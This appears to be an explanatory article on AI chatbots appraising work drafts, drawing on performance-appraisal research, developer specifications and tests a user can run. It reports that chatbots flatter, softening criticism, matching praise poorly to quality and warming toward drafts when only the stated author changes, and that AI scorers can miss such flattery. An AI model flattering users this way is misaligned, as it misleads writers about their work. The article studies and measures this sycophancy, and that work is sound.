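The second reply identifies the standard and whose it is. Whitaker and colleagues found that working students who asked for more feedback had a clearer idea of what their job required, and that this clarity explained part or all of the link between asking and their supervisors' ratings. One survey can't show that the clarity improved their work, but a comment is hard to use if you don't know what standard it's based on. Without the guidelines, the chatbot should have said that it was relying on a general idea of a good proposal.

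The appraisal also contains no comments about the analyst herself. Kluger and DeNisi's theory predicts that calling her a "gifted writer" will draw her attention away from the budget, though the evidence for the theory is indirect. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite research that links praise for the person to self-worth that depends on success, and links praise for how the person worked to greater persistence. Much of that research involved children, so it is only suggestive for an experienced analyst.

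An AI should give a draft the same verdict it would give if a stranger had written it. There is good evidence that chatbots break this rule, because their comments became warmer when experimenters changed only the stated author. It is less clear how much harm this does, since people with a candid assistant did not write detectably better final emails than other people. The explanation can still vary with the writer. A newcomer may need to see what a three-year budget looks like, but he should be told that his draft isn't ready, just as an experienced writer would be.

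The honest reply praises only the summary, so she knows she can stop rewriting it. Vennemeyer and colleagues draw on a 2002 review by Henderlong and Lepper, who argued that praise helps only when people think they deserve it. The tests of four models show fairly clearly that chatbots match praise to quality poorly, but they don't show that writers suffer as a result. If chatbots matched praise to quality properly, they would also give more praise to an outstanding proposal.

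The chatbot admits that it hasn't seen the committee's past decisions. *Managerial Discretion in the Use of Self-ratings in an Appraisal System* (Inderrieden, Allen and Keaveny, 2004) cites studies linking fair appraisals to how well the rater knows the employee's work. These studies only indirectly support requiring the chatbot to admit this gap, because the admission doesn't make it better informed. But the admission does show the analyst which questions are still open.

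The evidence for asking people to assess themselves first is mixed. In a 1968 study by Bassett and Meyer, which Inderrieden and colleagues describe, employees who had rated themselves were more likely to consider their manager's criticism justified. The managers in that study didn't prepare ratings of their own. Managers also prepared ratings in *Self-appraisal and perceptions of the appraisal discussion* (1993), a field experiment by Roberson and colleagues with 151 employees and 81 managers. Employees randomly assigned to rate themselves were no more satisfied with the discussion than the others, and didn't think it was any fairer. Roberson and colleagues suspected that a formal self-rating raises people's expectations.

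Chatbots tend to agree with whatever users say about their own work, so the chatbot should ask the analyst to write down her assessment and keep it to herself until she has read the chatbot's appraisal. This takes five minutes, and even if it doesn't help her accept criticism, it gives her a way to notice if she is becoming dependent on the chatbot.

The suggestion to ask someone who knows the committee has the least direct support. In hypothetical scenarios, people wanted a colleague's opinion less after using AI, but nobody seems to have tested whether a reminder from the chatbot would change that. Suggesting a specific question will probably work better than general advice to consult others, because a colleague can answer it in a minute.

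### A checklist for regular use

These requirements apply to a single reply. To assess a chatbot that staff use every week, an employer could borrow from the Feedback Environment Scale, which Steelman, Levy and Snell published in 2004. Employees use it to rate their supervisor and coworkers on seven qualities that support feedback. The table gives the qualities, as listed by Whitaker and colleagues, and adds what each might mean for a private chatbot.

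| Quality on the scale | Likely performance of a chatbot | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | Good on details, weaker on whether a case convinces | Comments specific enough to act on |
| Credibility | Broad expertise, little local knowledge | A stated standard and stated limits |
| Considerate delivery | Usually polite | Criticism of the work only |
| Favourable feedback | Plentiful, but poorly matched to quality | More praise for better work |
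| Unfavourable feedback | Often softened or missing | Serious faults first, with their consequences |
| Availability | Nearly constant | Some sign of when to stop revising |
| Encouragement to ask | High, since it never gets annoyed | Encouragement to ask colleagues too |

Whitaker and colleagues combined the seven qualities into one score for each source. An employer shouldn't do that with a chatbot, because one that is polite, available and quick to praise could score well overall even if it hardly ever criticised anything. The scale measures only what employees think of a source. Staff who don't recognise flattery may rate a flattering chatbot as highly credible, so the employer also has to test whether its appraisals are accurate.

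### Should the same judge coach and rate?

The classic argument for separating coaching from rating comes from General Electric, where the psychologist Herbert Meyer directed personnel research for about twenty years. The company wanted formal appraisals for all salaried staff, and his team was puzzled to find that these often seemed to do more harm than good. Meyer recalls in *Autobiographical Sketch* that supervisors who made real distinctions between people and told them what to improve got much worse reactions than those who treated appraisals as a formality and perhaps rated everyone highly.

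The team's best-known paper is *Split Roles in Performance Appraisal* (Meyer, Kay and French, 1965). Williams (1970) summarises the findings in a thesis on appraisal. Criticism worsened performance, praise had little effect, and most employees became defensive when their manager criticised them. Repeated criticism did more damage to people who already had low self-esteem. Only 2 of the 92 employees thought their performance was below average. If they were a typical group, about half must have been, so an honest rating would have been bad news for dozens of them.

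*Whither Performance Appraisal* attributes the difficulty to a conflict of roles. Employees value feedback from a manager who acts as a counsellor, but most appraisal systems also make the manager a judge who influences pay and promotion. The analyst would show her weak budget to a counsellor but hide it from a judge. Meyer's team got much better results from setting short-term goals and reviewing progress often than from the usual appraisals.

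Not all the evidence favours completely separating administrative from developmental feedback. A management textbook from BCcampus cites research in which people tended to consider appraisals more effective when companies tied them to rewards. In *Administrative and Developmental Functions in Performance Appraisals*, Stephan and Dorfman (1989) found that feedback in an administrative format improved people's accuracy but not their speed, while feedback in a developmental format did the reverse. Someone checking a budget might prefer the gain in accuracy.

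A private chatbot already separates coaching from rating in the way that mattered most at General Electric, because it has no influence on the analyst's pay. An employer can undo this by using her conversations with it in her annual review. If a company wants AI to both coach and rate its staff, it should keep the coaching conversations out of the ratings and tell staff so. Otherwise, they will ask for coaching only on work that is already good.

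She can also separate advice from the verdict herself. While she is still drafting, she can ask only for the most important improvements. When she has to decide whether to submit, she can start a new conversation and ask only for a verdict against the guidelines. Otherwise the chatbot may be judging a draft it has just helped to write.

### What developers say they want

The two best-known developers both say they want this kind of candour. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, asks Claude to be honest as well as helpful. It rules out flattery and even white lies, although Claude can choose what to emphasise and can phrase bad news kindly. Anthropic describes balancing honesty with compassion as one of the difficult trade-offs the document gives advice on.

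The constitution also allows for reliance on Claude that people would endorse if they thought about it. An analyst who just wants the project funded might happily let Claude check every budget. A newcomer who wants to learn to write proposals probably wouldn't, so Claude would need to know which one it was helping.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI wants its models to "give critical feedback when appropriate". In an earlier revision of the Spec, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*, OpenAI asked for "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". According to techyes, OpenAI's Jang said users shouldn't need carefully engineered prompts to stop a model from simply agreeing with them.

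So the companies' aims are similar, and both allow tact. One practical difference is that OpenAI lets developers and users override most of the Spec's guidelines. A firm that sells a writing coach built on an OpenAI model might tell the model to criticize more gently, and the analyst might never find out.

Neither document shows how the models behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the Spec. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe tests in which one AI plays the user and another scores the conversation for sycophancy and other faults. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 also looked for "wet blanket" replies, and this check makes it harder for a model to look honest just by being gloomy.

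These tests are useful for comparing models, but AI scorers can miss flattery, and the analyst can learn little about project proposals from an average across many subjects.

### Checks that anyone can run

The analyst can learn a lot about her chatbot in an afternoon of testing. She should start a new conversation for each request and turn off any stored memory, so that the chatbot has no access to its earlier answers or to stored information that identifies the work as hers.

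She should first find out how much the AI's mark varies when neither her work nor her request has changed. Suppose she asks for a mark out of ten five times, in the same words, and gets 7, 8, 7, 6 and 7. The average is 7, and the standard deviation, which measures spread, is about 0.7. The difference between two single marks then has a standard deviation of 0.7 × √2, or about 1. If her mark rises from 7 to 8 after a revision, the rise may be due to chance alone.

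Next she can repeat the five requests but say that someone else wrote the draft. Suppose the marks are now 6, 6, 7, 5 and 6, which average 6. Chance alone would typically move the gap between two averages of five marks by 0.7 × √(1/5 + 1/5), or about 0.45 points, so a gap of a whole point probably reflects a bias towards the author. In everyday use, she can reduce this bias by not mentioning who wrote the draft or how she feels about it.

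A chatbot that gives consistent answers can still be wrong. She can test its accuracy by having it rank ten old proposals that she is allowed to share, five funded and five rejected, with the names and outcomes removed. Comparing each funded proposal with each rejected one gives 25 pairs. A chatbot that guessed would rank the funded proposal higher in 12.5 pairs on average, and in 20 or more about once in 13 attempts, so a score of 20 would be encouraging but not conclusive. Even an excellent judge might not reach 25, because committees sometimes reject good proposals for reasons that don't appear in the text.

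She can also plant a fault, for instance by deleting the second and third years from a funded budget, and then ask for an appraisal without hinting at it. If the chatbot doesn't notice, she shouldn't rely on it to check budgets.

An employer can run the same checks with more proposals and several chatbots, and repeat them whenever a developer updates its model. It should also have some managers rank the proposals, so that it can compare the chatbots with people as well as with a perfect score. Where a chatbot gets 18 pairs right, for example, the managers might get 17.

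### When candour might do harm

Users may not like a chatbot that passes these checks. Participants in Naveed and Fain's study gave the candid assistant the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. Yet in an international survey that the paper cites, people describing what they wanted from AI mentioned truthfulness more than any other value.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Is HR Missing the Point on Performance Feedback?* argues that employees' dislike of feedback is hardly a reason for managers not to give it. That argument applies better to managers than to chatbots, because the analyst can switch chatbots in a minute, and a candid one does no good if nobody uses it. Tact should help, and the honest appraisal of her proposal isn't rude. An employer can also choose a chatbot by how well it ranks old proposals instead of by how much staff enjoy it. Developers that compete for users are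 less free to put accuracy ahead of enjoyment.

Novices are harder to appraise honestly, because criticism may make them give up. They use praise partly to decide whether a goal is worth pursuing, and at General Electric repeated criticism did the most damage to people with low self-esteem. But a novice who is wrongly told that his draft is excellent will submit it and learn about its flaws from the committee, which may discourage him more than hearing about them from the AI would have.

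The chatbot can make criticism less discouraging for a newcomer without changing its verdict. According to *The Effects of Performance Review in Appraisal* (Fletcher, 1986), the benefits of criticism depend on how much there is, whether the review also covers strengths, and how clear and relevant the comments are. If the newcomer's draft has fifteen faults, the chatbot could describe only the two worst and say which to fix first. If the draft is better than his last one, the chatbot can encourage him by saying so.

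Blunt feedback becomes dangerous when it rests on a wrong standard. Suppose the chatbot applies the rule that good proposals have short budgets and firmly tells the analyst to delete everything after year one. That would do more damage than a vague compliment. The chatbot should therefore be firm only about things she can check, such as a missing year of costs. If it rates the case for the project as unconvincing, it should present this as one reader's reaction and give reasons. If it also states its standard, she can reject a bad one before acting on it.

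Some users ask for "brutal honesty" to get candour, but this mainly requests a tone, which a chatbot can supply without judging any better. Asking it to play a hostile committee member may give the analyst some useful objections, but she shouldn't mistake them for Claude's own verdict. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that Anthropic treats playing devil's advocate as a "performative assertion", which doesn't count as a lie.

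Naveed and Fain set a better example by instructing their candid assistant to judge claims on their merits, change its position only for new evidence or a good reason, and remain respectful. On questions about language research, these instructions reduced GPT-5.4-mini's rate of agreement with the user's stated view from 71.7% to 54.8%.

The analyst can test whether a harsher prompt is more informative by trying it on the ten old proposals. If the chatbot criticizes the funded ones as severely as the rejected ones, its criticism is no more useful for judging her own draft than its praise was.
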